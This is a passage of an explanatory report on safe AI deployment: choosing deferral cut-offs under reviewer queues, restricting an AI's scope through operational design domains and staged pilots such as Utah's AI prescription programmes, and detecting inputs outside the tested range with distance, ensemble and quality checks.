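Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best confidence cut-off when reviewers have a queue. Their rule is Chow's, with the extra waiting a review causes added to its cost. At the earlier costs of $2,000 for an error and $20 for a review, the cut-off is 0.99 when nobody is waiting. If each day's delay costs $10 and the wait is a week, a review costs about $90 and the cut-off falls to about 0.955. It should fall a little further if the review also delays the cases behind it.

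This minimises the total cost, but an answer scoring 0.97 goes to a reviewer on a quiet day and straight to the patient on a busy one. The paper's model also limits the length of the queue, and once the queue is full, the AI's answer goes out however low its score. That may be acceptable for customer support, but a hospital would need a safer rule. The model also assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that it is possible to put a price on a day's delay.

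Saketos and colleagues identify another problem. A system that learns from its reviewers receives the correct answer only for the cases it declines. If a few lucky results make answers scored 0.9 look more reliable than they are, the system stops referring those cases and never receives the answers that would correct its estimate. Their algorithm starts with a pessimistic estimate of reliability at each confidence level and refers more cases until it has enough evidence.

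Reducing the number of readings may also save less time than a hospital expects. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, calculated that replacing one of the two readers in Norway's breast screening programme with AI would halve reading time, from 6.5 to 3.3 person-years. But reading takes up only 9% of the radiologists' working time, so the saving would be 4.5% of their total time. If the AI also raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than the time saved on reading.

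### Harder cases, false alarms and lost practice

Declined cases take longer than average because they are harder. In the German study, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, a team with time for 150 average examinations a day could read only about 114 of the harder ones. In the example above, the backlog would grow by about 86 cases a day instead of 50.

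Reviewers are also less accurate on these cases. When Bondi and colleagues' participants saw no prediction, they were right on 66% of the declined photographs that the AI had classified correctly, but on only 51% of those it had got wrong. This is a problem for any cut-off, because the reviewer is there to correct the AI's errors. Reviewers may also find the work more demanding. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study rated the same cases as slightly more difficult when the AI withheld some of its advice.

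Some systems send people alarms as well as doubtful cases, and most of the alarms may be false, as they were with Epic's sepsis model. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly or less carefully after many false alarms. Part of it may be ordinary learning, as when Li and Steyvers observed that people trusted an overconfident AI less each time it was wrong. A nurse who has seen mostly false alarms is right to expect the next one to be false, but can still miss a patient who needs help. Lowering the alarm threshold to catch more patients could therefore backfire, because staff would take each alarm less seriously.

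Reviewers may also lose skill. With CoDoC, radiologists would read a third as many mammograms, and few of them would be straightforward. Someone who rarely sees normal images may become worse at recognising an unusual one. New radiologists might never get the practice that taught their older colleagues to handle the difficult cases. The hospital may not notice until the software breaks down and people have to read everything again. It could mix some ordinary cases into the reviewers' queue to keep them in practice, though this would use up some of the time saved. If those cases are a random sample of the ones the AI has decided, the reviews would also reveal some of its confident errors.

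Most methods for choosing which cases to refer ignore changes in reviewers' performance. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* lists changes in experts' behaviour and limits on their availability as outside its theory. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time and cites other recent work on rules that account for fatigue. Until such methods are in use, an organisation can measure its reviewers' accuracy regularly and recalculate the cut-off when their accuracy changes.

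### Second models, further tests and cautious defaults

A person is not always the best fallback, and for a moving vehicle there may be no time to ask one. The main alternatives for a decision like the hospital's are:

| Fallback | When it works well | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | The decision can wait, and people do better than the AI on these cases | Queues, and reactions to the AI's silence |
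| Several senior reviewers | Difficult cases are few | Uses the scarcest staff |
| A second model | Volumes are high or time is short | May repeat the first model's errors |
| A further test | A reliable test exists | Cost, delay and sometimes harm to the patient |
| A cautious default | One kind of error is much worse than the other | Creates work for somebody else |

A second model can shorten the queue. If the first model declines 200 cases a day and a second one can safely decide 120 of them, 80 are left, which is within the reviewers' capacity of 150. But the second model's accuracy on ordinary cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on these. If both models were trained on similar images, they may perform poorly on the same ones. The hospital therefore has to test the second model on cases that the first has declined.

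When the AI declines a case, ordering a further test may be better than asking a person to decide. In the tuberculosis study, X-rays were used to decide who should have a laboratory test. For the three systems that benefited from CoDoC, the published figures work out at roughly 5, 13 and 16 radiologist readings for each unnecessary laboratory test avoided. If a test costs less than that many readings, the clinic should probably skip the radiologist and test everyone whose X-ray the AI declines.

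The right default for a declined case that no one can review depends on which error does more harm. A police force should treat a doubtful face match as no match, while a hospital should raise the alarm for a possible collapsed lung. In this report's first example, the hospital's AI declined 200 X-rays, 30 of which showed collapsed lungs. At $200 for a false alarm and $10,000 for a miss, raising the alarm for all 200 patients would cost 170 × $200, or $34,000. Having radiologists read the images at $20 each would cost $4,000, plus $10,000 for every collapse they missed. Even if the radiologists raised no false alarms, raising the alarm for everyone would be cheaper once they missed more than three of the 30.

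This assumes that the emergency team could respond to 200 alarms, which is doubtful. Cautious defaults often move the bottleneck to a step that takes more staff time. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute to read a mammogram but an hour to assess a woman who has been recalled, so recalling one woman without a reading takes as much radiologist time as 60 readings.

A hospital with 200 declined cases and time to review 150 could still use a default for the other 50. The best cases for this are those where a reviewer is unlikely to improve on the default, such as cases with a high probability of disease, where the alarm is probably right. If the hospital doesn't choose in advance, the 50 will be whichever cases are last in the queue.

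## Restricting the situations an AI may handle

Because a confidence cut-off sorts cases one at a time, an organisation can only estimate how many cases, and what kinds, will reach its reviewers. A scope limit determines in advance which groups of cases will go to the fallback, so the organisation can staff it accordingly.

### Five kinds of limit

Scope limits can restrict people, inputs, the environment, actions or the system's independence, and most real systems combine several. Many examples here come from Utah, which temporarily waives some professional rules so that companies can test AI under supervision. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Nolla Health's AI issues new acne prescriptions on terms set out in the same office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Legion Health's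 AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

| What the limit restricts | Real example |
|---|---|
| People | Nolla's AI may not treat anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding |
| Inputs | Doctronic's AI needs a photograph of a prescription label or pill bottle that matches the patient's name |
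| Environment | Until November 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis did not take public passengers on freeways |
| Actions | Doctronic's AI may renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days, but may not start one or change a dose |
| Independence | A clinician checks Legion's first 250 renewal requests before anything goes to a pharmacy |

Limits on actions are especially useful because they cap the harm even when the system misjudges the case. Nolla's AI can prescribe only a few creams and gels. If it mistakes a rash for acne, the patient may get an irritating cream, but the AI can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne pill that causes severe birth defects.

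A restriction on which patients an AI may handle is only as reliable as the information used to apply it. A company can check a patient's age against an identity document, but it will usually have to take her word that she isn't pregnant. Nolla's AI must also exclude patients with severe acne. It works from photographs of the face and structured clinical data, so the severity check probably depends on the same software whose errors the restriction is meant to contain.

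### When narrowing the scope helps

Suppose an organisation has 100,000 cases of three kinds, and that people make errors on 2% of every kind.

| Kind of case | Cases | AI error rate | Errors if the AI decides | Errors if people decide |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Common | 80,000 | 0.2% | 160 | 1,600 |
| Less common | 15,000 | 1% | 150 | 300 |
| Rare | 5,000 | 8% | 400 | 100 |

The rare cases make up 5% of the total but account for more than half of the AI's 710 errors. The organisation could exclude only these cases from the AI's scope, or the less common ones as well.

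| What the AI handles | Coverage | AI errors | Human errors | Total | AI's selective error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 100% | 710 | 0 | 710 | 0.71% |
| All but the rare cases | 95% | 310 | 100 | 410 | 0.33% |
| Only the common cases | 80% | 160 | 400 | 560 | 0.20% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | – |

Excluding the rare cases prevents 300 errors. Also excluding the less common cases causes 150 additional errors, because people do worse on them than the AI does. Narrowing the scope reduces errors only in cases where the fallback does better than the AI.

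As with a cut-off, the AI's selective error rate keeps falling as the scope narrows, even when the total rises. A vendor that is responsible only for the AI's errors will therefore favour a narrower scope than the organisation should want.

People may also do worse on the rare cases than on the rest. If they got 10% of the rare cases wrong, excluding those cases would raise the total from 710 to 810.

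An organisation also needs to know the AI's error rate on each kind of case, but an ordinary test set contains too few rare cases to estimate the rate for them precisely. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain about 50 rare ones, with perhaps 4 errors. The 95% confidence interval for the AI's error rate on rare cases would run from about 2% to 19%, so the AI might make errors no more often than people do, or nearly ten times as often. To get a more precise estimate, the organisation has to collect rare cases deliberately.

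Harm also depends on how many cases the system handles. If it makes 410 errors in 100,000 cases, it will make about 4,100 once the company sells it to ten times as many hospitals. Even with a narrow scope, the company therefore has reason to keep counting errors as use grows.

### How engineers write an operational design domain

In driving and aviation, the scope of a system is called its operational design domain, or ODD. Driving engineers typically list road types, speeds, weather, lighting and the geographical area. In aviation, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an ODD as a set of parameters, each with a range of permitted values and, where relevant, how often the values occur. It sorts the parameters into those for the environment (such as temperature or ice), the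 aircraft's operation (such as altitude or angle of attack), and the system's health (such as whether it must still work after a sensor fails).

Their example is a machine-learning component for take-off. Its ODD covers speeds up to Mach 0.4, or 40% of the speed of sound, and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. But the engineers have too little data on take-offs below sea level to train a model for them, so they restrict the model itself to altitudes at or above sea level. The rest of the component has to recognise a take-off from an airport below sea level and handle it some other way.

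Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the designers never meant to include cargo aircraft, the limit is correct and the airline has to respect it. If they did mean to include them, the limit is a mistake, which will become apparent in service when aircraft keep exceeding it.

Engineers trace tests to an ODD by dividing each parameter's range into intervals called bins and recording which combination of bins each test belongs to. A driving system with five road types, four kinds of weather, three light levels and four speed bands has 240 combinations. Five well-chosen test drives could include every bin at least once, but they would cover only 5 of the 240 combinations. A system that handles rain and darkness separately may still fail on a fast road in the rain at night.

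### The European demand for complete coverage

Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with enough completeness (no gaps within the boundary) and representativeness (data that resemble real operations). The guidance suggests dividing the parameter space into small blocks but doesn't specify how to show that the coverage is complete.

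Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method in five steps:

1. Merge parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out which parameters depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or cannot be dangerous.
4. Divide what remains into bins, with smaller bins where small differences matter more for safety.
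5. Check that at least one test falls in every combination, and run new tests for those that are missing.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Five variables describe an encounter: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous instruction. The bins multiply to

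100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations.

Stefani and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies level and left out the previous instruction, which reduced the number of combinations to 192,000. They then removed states in which a near-collision could not happen in the time left. For example, an aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close about 320 feet in six seconds. If a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically, a gap of more than 420 feet is safe with six seconds left. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

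Existing simulations had produced 1.97 million rows of data but covered only 2,001 of the combinations, or 2.6%. Even a very large dataset can therefore leave most of an ODD untested. The low figure is not evidence against VerticalCAS, because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The method also lists the missing combinations, which engineers can then simulate.

The reductions deserve as much scrutiny as the final percentage. Most of the drop from 55 million came from fixing one variable and ignoring another, so even full coverage would not show how the system behaves when the other aircraft climbs. Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart also seems less safe than excluding those where they are too far apart to collide, because a faulty instruction could turn them back towards each other and the tests would not have covered this.

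Coverage is also weak evidence about each combination. A combination counts as covered after one test, and Stefani and colleagues stress that this doesn't show the system behaves correctly there. By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below 1% in every combination would take about 300 error-free tests in each, or 23 million in all. Simulations may make such testing feasible for a small system, but hardly for one with dozens of parameters.

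### Boundaries that the model does not share

People define an ODD in terms they understand, such as rain or road type, but a model's errors may depend on other conditions. A camera-based system might work well in heavy rain but fail in low sun on a wet road after the rain has stopped. If the ODD's parameters don't include the angle of the sun, engineers can reach 100% coverage without ever testing low sun. Dividing the existing parameters into finer bins would not help, because the sun's angle would still be missing.

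Kaakai and colleagues call such cases "novelty" data. They lie within the written ODD, but another parameter would have excluded them. Errors can also make data look permitted. In their take-off example, an altitude of 6,000 metres (nearly 20,000 feet) is above the limit, but it passes the check if someone records it as 6,000 feet. Stefani and colleagues add that a network can treat very different inputs as nearly the same, or nearly identical inputs as different, so covering the inputs evenly doesn't ensure even coverage of the network's internal representations.

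In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's taxis had illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times. The taxis were driving where they were permitted to, and no map or weather limit would exclude encounters with stopped school buses. Waymo issued a software recall that December.

Written limits are still useful despite this objection, because a pilot, an inspector or a court can check whether it was raining but not whether an input was easy for a neural network. But a written boundary is better treated as a hypothesis about where the system works. If failures cluster inside the boundary, the organisation should add a parameter to it or exclude the situation until the problem is fixed. Detecting unfamiliar inputs automatically is a separate safeguard.

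### Staged widening in Utah

Organisations often start with a narrow scope and widen it as evidence accumulates. Nolla's acne pilot, which began in autumn 2026, gives the AI more independence in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily afterwards. After that, doctors review a sample each week. The kinds of patient and the list of treatments stay the same throughout.

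The state describes rules that are stricter in some ways. Two doctors must approve each early prescription. To advance, the AI must agree with the doctors in at least 95% of hundreds of cases and miss no "hard stops", the rules that exclude patients such as pregnant women. The state also says the later reviews are weekly and then monthly, which doesn't match the other description.

Doctronic's renewal pilot started a year earlier and covered many more drugs, but did not let the AI begin a treatment. Under its agreement, doctors would check the first 250 patients' renewals in advance, the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Legion's agreement has similar stages but stricter pass marks than Nolla's. The last column in this table gives the 95% upper bound on the true rate of disagreement for a system that only just passed.

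| Stage | Cases | Agreement required | True disagreement could be as high as |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nolla, first | 100 | 95% | 10% |
| Legion, first | 250 | more than 98% | 3.6% |
| Legion, second | 1,000 | 99% | 1.7% |

Nolla reports that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. If so, the AI already meets the 95% mark, and the condition on hard stops matters more. But hard stops may be uncommon. If one patient in ten triggers one, 300 cases would include only 30, and a system that catches all 30 could still miss nearly 10% of hard stops in the long run.

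Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. If doctors would approve 95% of renewal requests, a program that approved everything would agree with them 95% of the time, while renewing every prescription that a doctor would have stopped. Doctronic therefore has to report agreement on approvals and denials separately. A doctor who sees the AI's recommendation first may also agree with it too readily, as the clinicians did when they saw wrong advice about respiratory failure.

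Early results sound encouraging. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other, the AI tends to be overcautious, and the disagreements generally carried mild risk. The slides give no figures, but the state has also started an independent evaluation, which should be more informative.

The evidence for starting the pilot was a poor match for the task. Doctronic's proposal cited a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's treatment plan aligned with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while renewing a prescription for a chronic condition requires noticing slow changes, such as a side effect or an overdue blood test. The proposal named the measures for each stage, including agreement with doctors, but set no pass mark.

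The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires a clinical reassessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which recommended suspending the pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still checking every renewal. This reasonably addressed the concern about patients at the time, but not whether the evidence would justify removing the check. The state made removal depend on consistent safety in the first stage.

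Utah's rule for advancing originally required 250 cases of any kind. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group. This is a substantial improvement because, if blood thinners made up 4% of requests, doctors would have checked only about ten blood thinner renewals under the old rule. Even if all ten were correct, that would not rule out an error rate of 25%.

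The state also removed flecainide and butalbital from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones, and butalbital is a sedative in some headache pills. The original list also included ketorolac, a painkiller whose US label limits the tablets to five days' use, even though the shortest renewal is 30 days. Other checks might have stopped such a renewal, but a list of permitted drugs needs the same review as the software.

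Rules can also narrow an AI's scope again if something goes wrong. After a severe adverse event or a critical failure, the acne pilot's rules require a report within 24 hours and a return to full human review. Setting such rules in advance is sensible, because a company that already depends on automation will have reasons to call an incident minor.

### A diagnostic device and a driverless taxi service

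In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised an eye-screening device called IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, to detect diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. The authorisation covered only adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease, and only images taken with one model of camera. The FDA advised against using the device for pregnant women, because the disease can progress quickly during pregnancy.

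Before the device was authorised, Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten primary care sites, the setting in which clinics would use it. It had to beat preset targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, and it reached about 87% and 91%. The trial gave better evidence than Utah had at the start of its pilots, because it tested the intended task in the intended setting and compared the device's results with an independent reading of the disease. But such a trial is slow and expensive, and its result applies only to the scope tested. A staged pilot can begin with less evidence because doctors catch errors in the meantime, provided they actually check the decisions and the stages are long enough.

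Waymo has gradually expanded where its driverless cars operate. It opened its driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, and later in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities, including Miami in early 2026. It began carrying employees on freeways in 2024 and members of the public in November 2025.

In 2025, the company's researchers published a comparison based on 56.7 million driverless miles. They estimated that its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. This supports continued use on city streets in the cities studied, but it is much weaker evidence for freeways, because the comparison covered surface streets. Freeways have no ordinary junctions or pedestrians, but crashes happen at higher speeds and stopping safely is harder. Employee rides could reveal common problems there, but not rare disasters.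 US drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes or deaths per 100 million miles, depending on which is counted, so by the 3/n rule it would take about 250 million miles without a death to show that a system does no worse. No company can gather that much evidence for every new type of road or city before operating there. Each expansion therefore relies partly on an argument that the new conditions resemble the old ones.

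### Use outside the approved scope

Software can enforce a limit by blocking forbidden actions, but a limit written in a manual works only if people follow it. Users may exceed it for a good reason, such as when a patient has no alternative, or because the tool has worked so well that they forget it has limits. The earlier tests then no longer protect the organisation, and the output often looks the same as before.

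US device law mainly binds the manufacturer. A device's intended use depends on the maker's labels, advertising and other statements, and on related evidence. The maker generally needs new clearance or approval before marketing the device for a major new use. Since 2022, the FDA has also been able to approve a plan for certain changes in advance, so the maker doesn't need a new application for each one. But federal law lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other conditions. A clinic that used IDx-DR to screen a 19-year-old would be outside the tested scope but wouldn't necessarily be breaking device law. It could still face a malpractice claim if it harmed the patient.

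Utah's agreements bind the company more directly. Doctronic may not use the waiver for anything outside its proposal, and the state can end the agreement at any time. But the waiver covers only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed FDA review before its pilot started. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically doesn't allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilots therefore depend partly on an FDA position that could change.

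The EU's AI Act goes further in binding the organisation that uses a system. For "high-risk" uses, which include many in policing, hiring and essential services, the provider must state the system's intended purpose and known limits, and consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. The organisation using the system must follow the instructions. If it changes an ordinary system's purpose to a high-risk one, it takes on the provider's legal duties, including testing and documentation. A company that used a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on these duties.

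These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Until then, any duty an organisation has to stay within a system's intended purpose must come from other laws, such as those on medical devices or data protection, or from its contract with the provider.

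## Recognising inputs outside the tested range

A duty to keep an AI system within its scope is useful only if somebody notices when a case falls outside it. An organisation can't rely on the confidence cut-off to catch these cases, because a classifier can assign high confidence to inputs it wasn't built for. It divides every possible input among a fixed set of answers. If a hospital's lung model receives an X-ray of a knee by mistake, it can only return "present" or "clear", with probabilities that add up to 1. Nothing in ordinary training stops it from assigning 0.99 to one of them.

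### High confidence far from the training data

Suppose a lung model uses only two measurements, so that every X-ray can be plotted as a point on a graph. Healthy patients form a cluster on the left and patients with a collapsed lung form one on the right, each centred two units from the boundary between them. If x is the distance to the right of the boundary, the model might give log-odds of 2x for a collapsed lung. The probability is then 0.98 at the centre of the right-hand cluster and rises to 0.99995 at x = 5, where the training data contained no patients.

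With a cut-off of 0.90, the model declines only points within about 1.1 units of the boundary. It decides every other point on the sheet, however far the point lies from both clusters.

The strip contains the ambiguous cases, which resemble both kinds of patient. In Gogulapati's test on small photographs, for example, the network labelled 67 dogs as cats and 66 cats as dogs. Unfamiliar inputs resemble neither kind, can lie anywhere on the sheet, and may need a different fallback. Radiologists routinely read ambiguous X-rays, but an unfamiliar one may need another specialist or an engineer to look at the scanner.

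Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, behave like the model in this example. Their units pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region its raw outputs are straight-line functions of the input. A point that moves outwards in a fixed direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, the top answer's lead over the others grows in proportion to the distance, so the probability the network gives it approaches 1. This holds in almost every direction, under a mild condition that trained networks practically always meet.

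Temperature scaling doesn't help. In the two-measurement example, a temperature of 2 changes the log-odds from 2x to x, so the model still reaches a probability of 0.99995, but at ten units from the boundary instead of five. Some other classifiers avoid the problem, such as networks that score an input by its closeness to stored training examples. Hein and colleagues show that these networks give nearly equal probabilities to all answers when the input is far from the training data.

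The proof doesn't apply directly to images, because no pixel can be brighter than white. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until each network was 99.9% confident about it, then cut the values back to the permitted range. Depending on the network, 98.7% to 99.9% of these meaningless images still received a confidence above 95%.

The researchers also tried ordinary pictures. The table shows how many pictures of the wrong kind passed a cut-off that accepted 95% of the right kind. The last column is for networks that they had also trained to give every class equal probability when shown noise.

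| Network trained on | Unfamiliar images | Accepted, ordinary training | Accepted, extra training on noise |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 12% | 0.3% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 37% | 31% |
| Photographs in 10 categories | House numbers | 78% | 12% |
| Photographs in 10 categories | Photographs in 100 other categories | 72% | 71% |

The extra training worked well on images that looked very different from the familiar ones but hardly at all on similar ones. These networks are small and old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current products perform. Similar images are still the main concern in a hospital, where someone is more likely to submit a child's chest X-ray by mistake than a photograph of a shirt.

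### Rules on known facts

The simplest safeguard is a scope check on recorded facts, like the hospital's rules on age and scanner. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of such rules at the German Aerospace Center. The researchers flew a drone in place of an air taxi, and its software used a downward-facing camera to look for people on the landing site. The rules required the drone to stay inside virtual fences on an airfield, at heights of 20 to 50 metres and speeds up to 10 metres per second, with the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. The researchers chose these limits based on the available training data and their engineering judgement.

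Even the height rule takes some calculation. Satellite positioning gives the height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracts the elevation of the ground, taken from a terrain map. An error in the map would shift the limit without anyone noticing.

The researchers labelled 587 images picked at random from 12 flights. Across all the images, the software found 51% of the people (mannequins were used for safety), and 74% of its detections were correct. In the images within the limits, it found 87% of the people, and 96% of its detections were correct.

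The size of the improvement depends on the mix of flights. Six of the 12 were deliberately flown outside at least one limit, for example at 80 metres or with the camera tilted by 45 degrees, and a drone that rarely left its limits would gain much less. The higher figures also leave out the rejected images, which the pilot must search without the software's help. Even within the limits, the software missed 13% of the mannequins, and rules about height or speed will not prevent those misses.

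This kind of rule raises false alarms just beyond its limits, where the model may still work well. Like any written boundary, it also misses conditions that nobody listed and errors in the recorded facts.

### Checks on input quality

An image can meet every rule and still be too dark or blurred to use. Torens and colleagues calculate four numbers for each frame. Brightness is the average grey level, saturation is the average strength of colour, and the edge score is the share of pixels where brightness changes sharply. To calculate entropy, their measure of contrast, they apply the semantic entropy formula to the share of pixels at each grey level and divide the result by its maximum.

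A developer can set fixed limits on these numbers, or reject values in the tails of their distribution in the training images. If each of the four checks rejects 1% of good frames and the system drops any frame that fails at least one check, it drops between 1% and 4% of good frames. At 15 frames a second, the most the drone's software can handle, even 1% would mean a false alarm about every seven seconds on average. A monitor should therefore probably wait for several bad frames before it interrupts a landing, although this would slow its response to a real fault.

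For the last flight, the researchers put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The edge score never exceeded 0.01 on that flight and never fell below 0.1 on the flights they compared it with, so any cut-off between those values would have separated the taped flight from the others. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a monitor that used only those three would have missed the fault. The test covered only one severe fault on one flight, and a thin film of dirt might give edge scores that overlap with those of clean images.

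### Distance from the training data

A sharp, well-exposed X-ray of a child passes any quality check. To catch it without a rule about age, a developer can use the numbers inside the network. Just before it gives an answer, a network reduces the image to a list of numbers called features, and an unfamiliar image may have unusual ones. Gogulapati's network has 512 features, and the distance score is

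d = √[(1/512) × Σ (uⱼ − cⱼ)²],

where uⱼ is the image's value on feature j, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and cⱼ is the average of that value over correctly classified images in the predicted category.

This formula ignores how features vary together. The Mahalanobis distance takes it into account:

d = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where x is the list of features, μ is their average and Σ here is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how closely each pair moves together. Suppose two features have a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. An image two standard deviations above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1. An image two above on one and two below on the other has a distance of 8.9, although both are equally far from the average on an ordinary ruler. Torens and colleagues use this distance to combine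 their four image measurements, without looking inside the network.

Developers rarely have a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs, so they usually set the cut-off using familiar inputs that were not used in training. If they choose the distance that 95% of these fall below, they fix the false alarm rate at 5%, but they don't know what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss. Suppose a hospital receives 1,000 X-rays, of which 10 are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 8 of the 10. It also flags about 50 familiar images, so only 14% of its alarms are real. If the 10 were a different kind of unfamiliar image and the detector caught only 2, the total number of alarms would fall only from about 58 to 52.

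In Gogulapati's November 2026 comparison, distance was worse than confidence at finding errors. Given one wrong answer and one right one, confidence identified the wrong one 92% of the time and distance 82%. With the same 1,000 labelled images and 5% limit as before, the system could decide 62% of cases using distance, compared with 85% using confidence.

*ShiftGuard* tested only unaltered images from the ten categories the network had learned. It therefore provides evidence about ordinary errors, but not about detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is the main purpose of the distance check. The results do favour keeping the confidence and distance checks separate, so that the system declines a case if either one fails. If a developer merges them into one score, high confidence can cancel out a large distance.

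Distance checks also fail when the network represents an unfamiliar input with features similar to those of familiar ones. Training favours features that distinguish between the answers the network is trained to give, so the network may discard details that would mark a child's X-ray as unusual.

### Disagreement among several models

Networks trained on the same data from different random starting points tend to agree where the data were plentiful and may differ elsewhere. A developer can measure the disagreement on a case as

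H(average probability) − average of H(each probability),

where H is again entropy, this time of each network's probabilities and with natural logarithms. Suppose five networks each give a 0.6 probability of a collapsed lung. The disagreement is zero, and the case looks ambiguous. If they give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.04 and 0.02 instead, the average is still 0.6 but the disagreement is 0.56, close to the maximum of 0.69. Each network is sure of its answer, and they contradict each other, which suggests an unfamiliar case.

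The developer can set the cut-off in the same way as for distance, at a level that few familiar cases exceed. False alarms will come from difficult but familiar cases that the networks happened to learn differently. Misses are more worrying, because all five networks can be confident in the same wrong answer far from the training data. They learned from the same data and may have picked up the same shortcut, and the proof by Hein and colleagues applies to each of them.

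### Why no detector works everywhere

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a detector trained only on familiar data cannot, in general, be guaranteed to approach the best possible performance as the data grow, regardless of which unfamiliar ("out-of-distribution") inputs arrive later.

One obstacle is that inputs outside the tested range can look the same as inputs within it. For example, a handwritten O can look exactly like a zero. A digit reader should perhaps reject some round shapes if it will later receive letters, but accept them all if it won't. The training data are the same in both cases, so no method can use them to determine whether letters will appear.

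Guarantees can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for one standard type of network, detection is then learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition in principle, but there are so many possible images that meeting it gives little practical assurance. Detection is more promising when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

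Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learning, in which the sample size needed can vary from problem to problem. They also note that detection works reasonably well in practice. An organisation can check this by collecting the unfamiliar inputs it most expects, such as X-rays of children or of the wrong body part and images from a new scanner, and measuring how many its detector catches, though the result will apply only to those kinds of input.

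### After the alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, something else has to take over. In the German design, the software stops relying on the person detector, a warning light comes on, and the pilot takes control with the camera picture still visible. The researchers tested the monitors in flight but not this handover, because they had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

The pilot may have little time to take over from the software. A drone climbing at 2 metres per second goes from 45 metres to its 50-metre limit in 2.5 seconds. Torens and colleagues therefore suggest several warning levels before the limit. In *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Sun (2022) proposes using failure rates measured in testing to make such warnings more accurate. Control could also switch between software and pilot every few seconds if the drone hovers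 at about 50 metres. A common remedy is to let the software resume only once the drone is well inside the limit, say below 45 metres.

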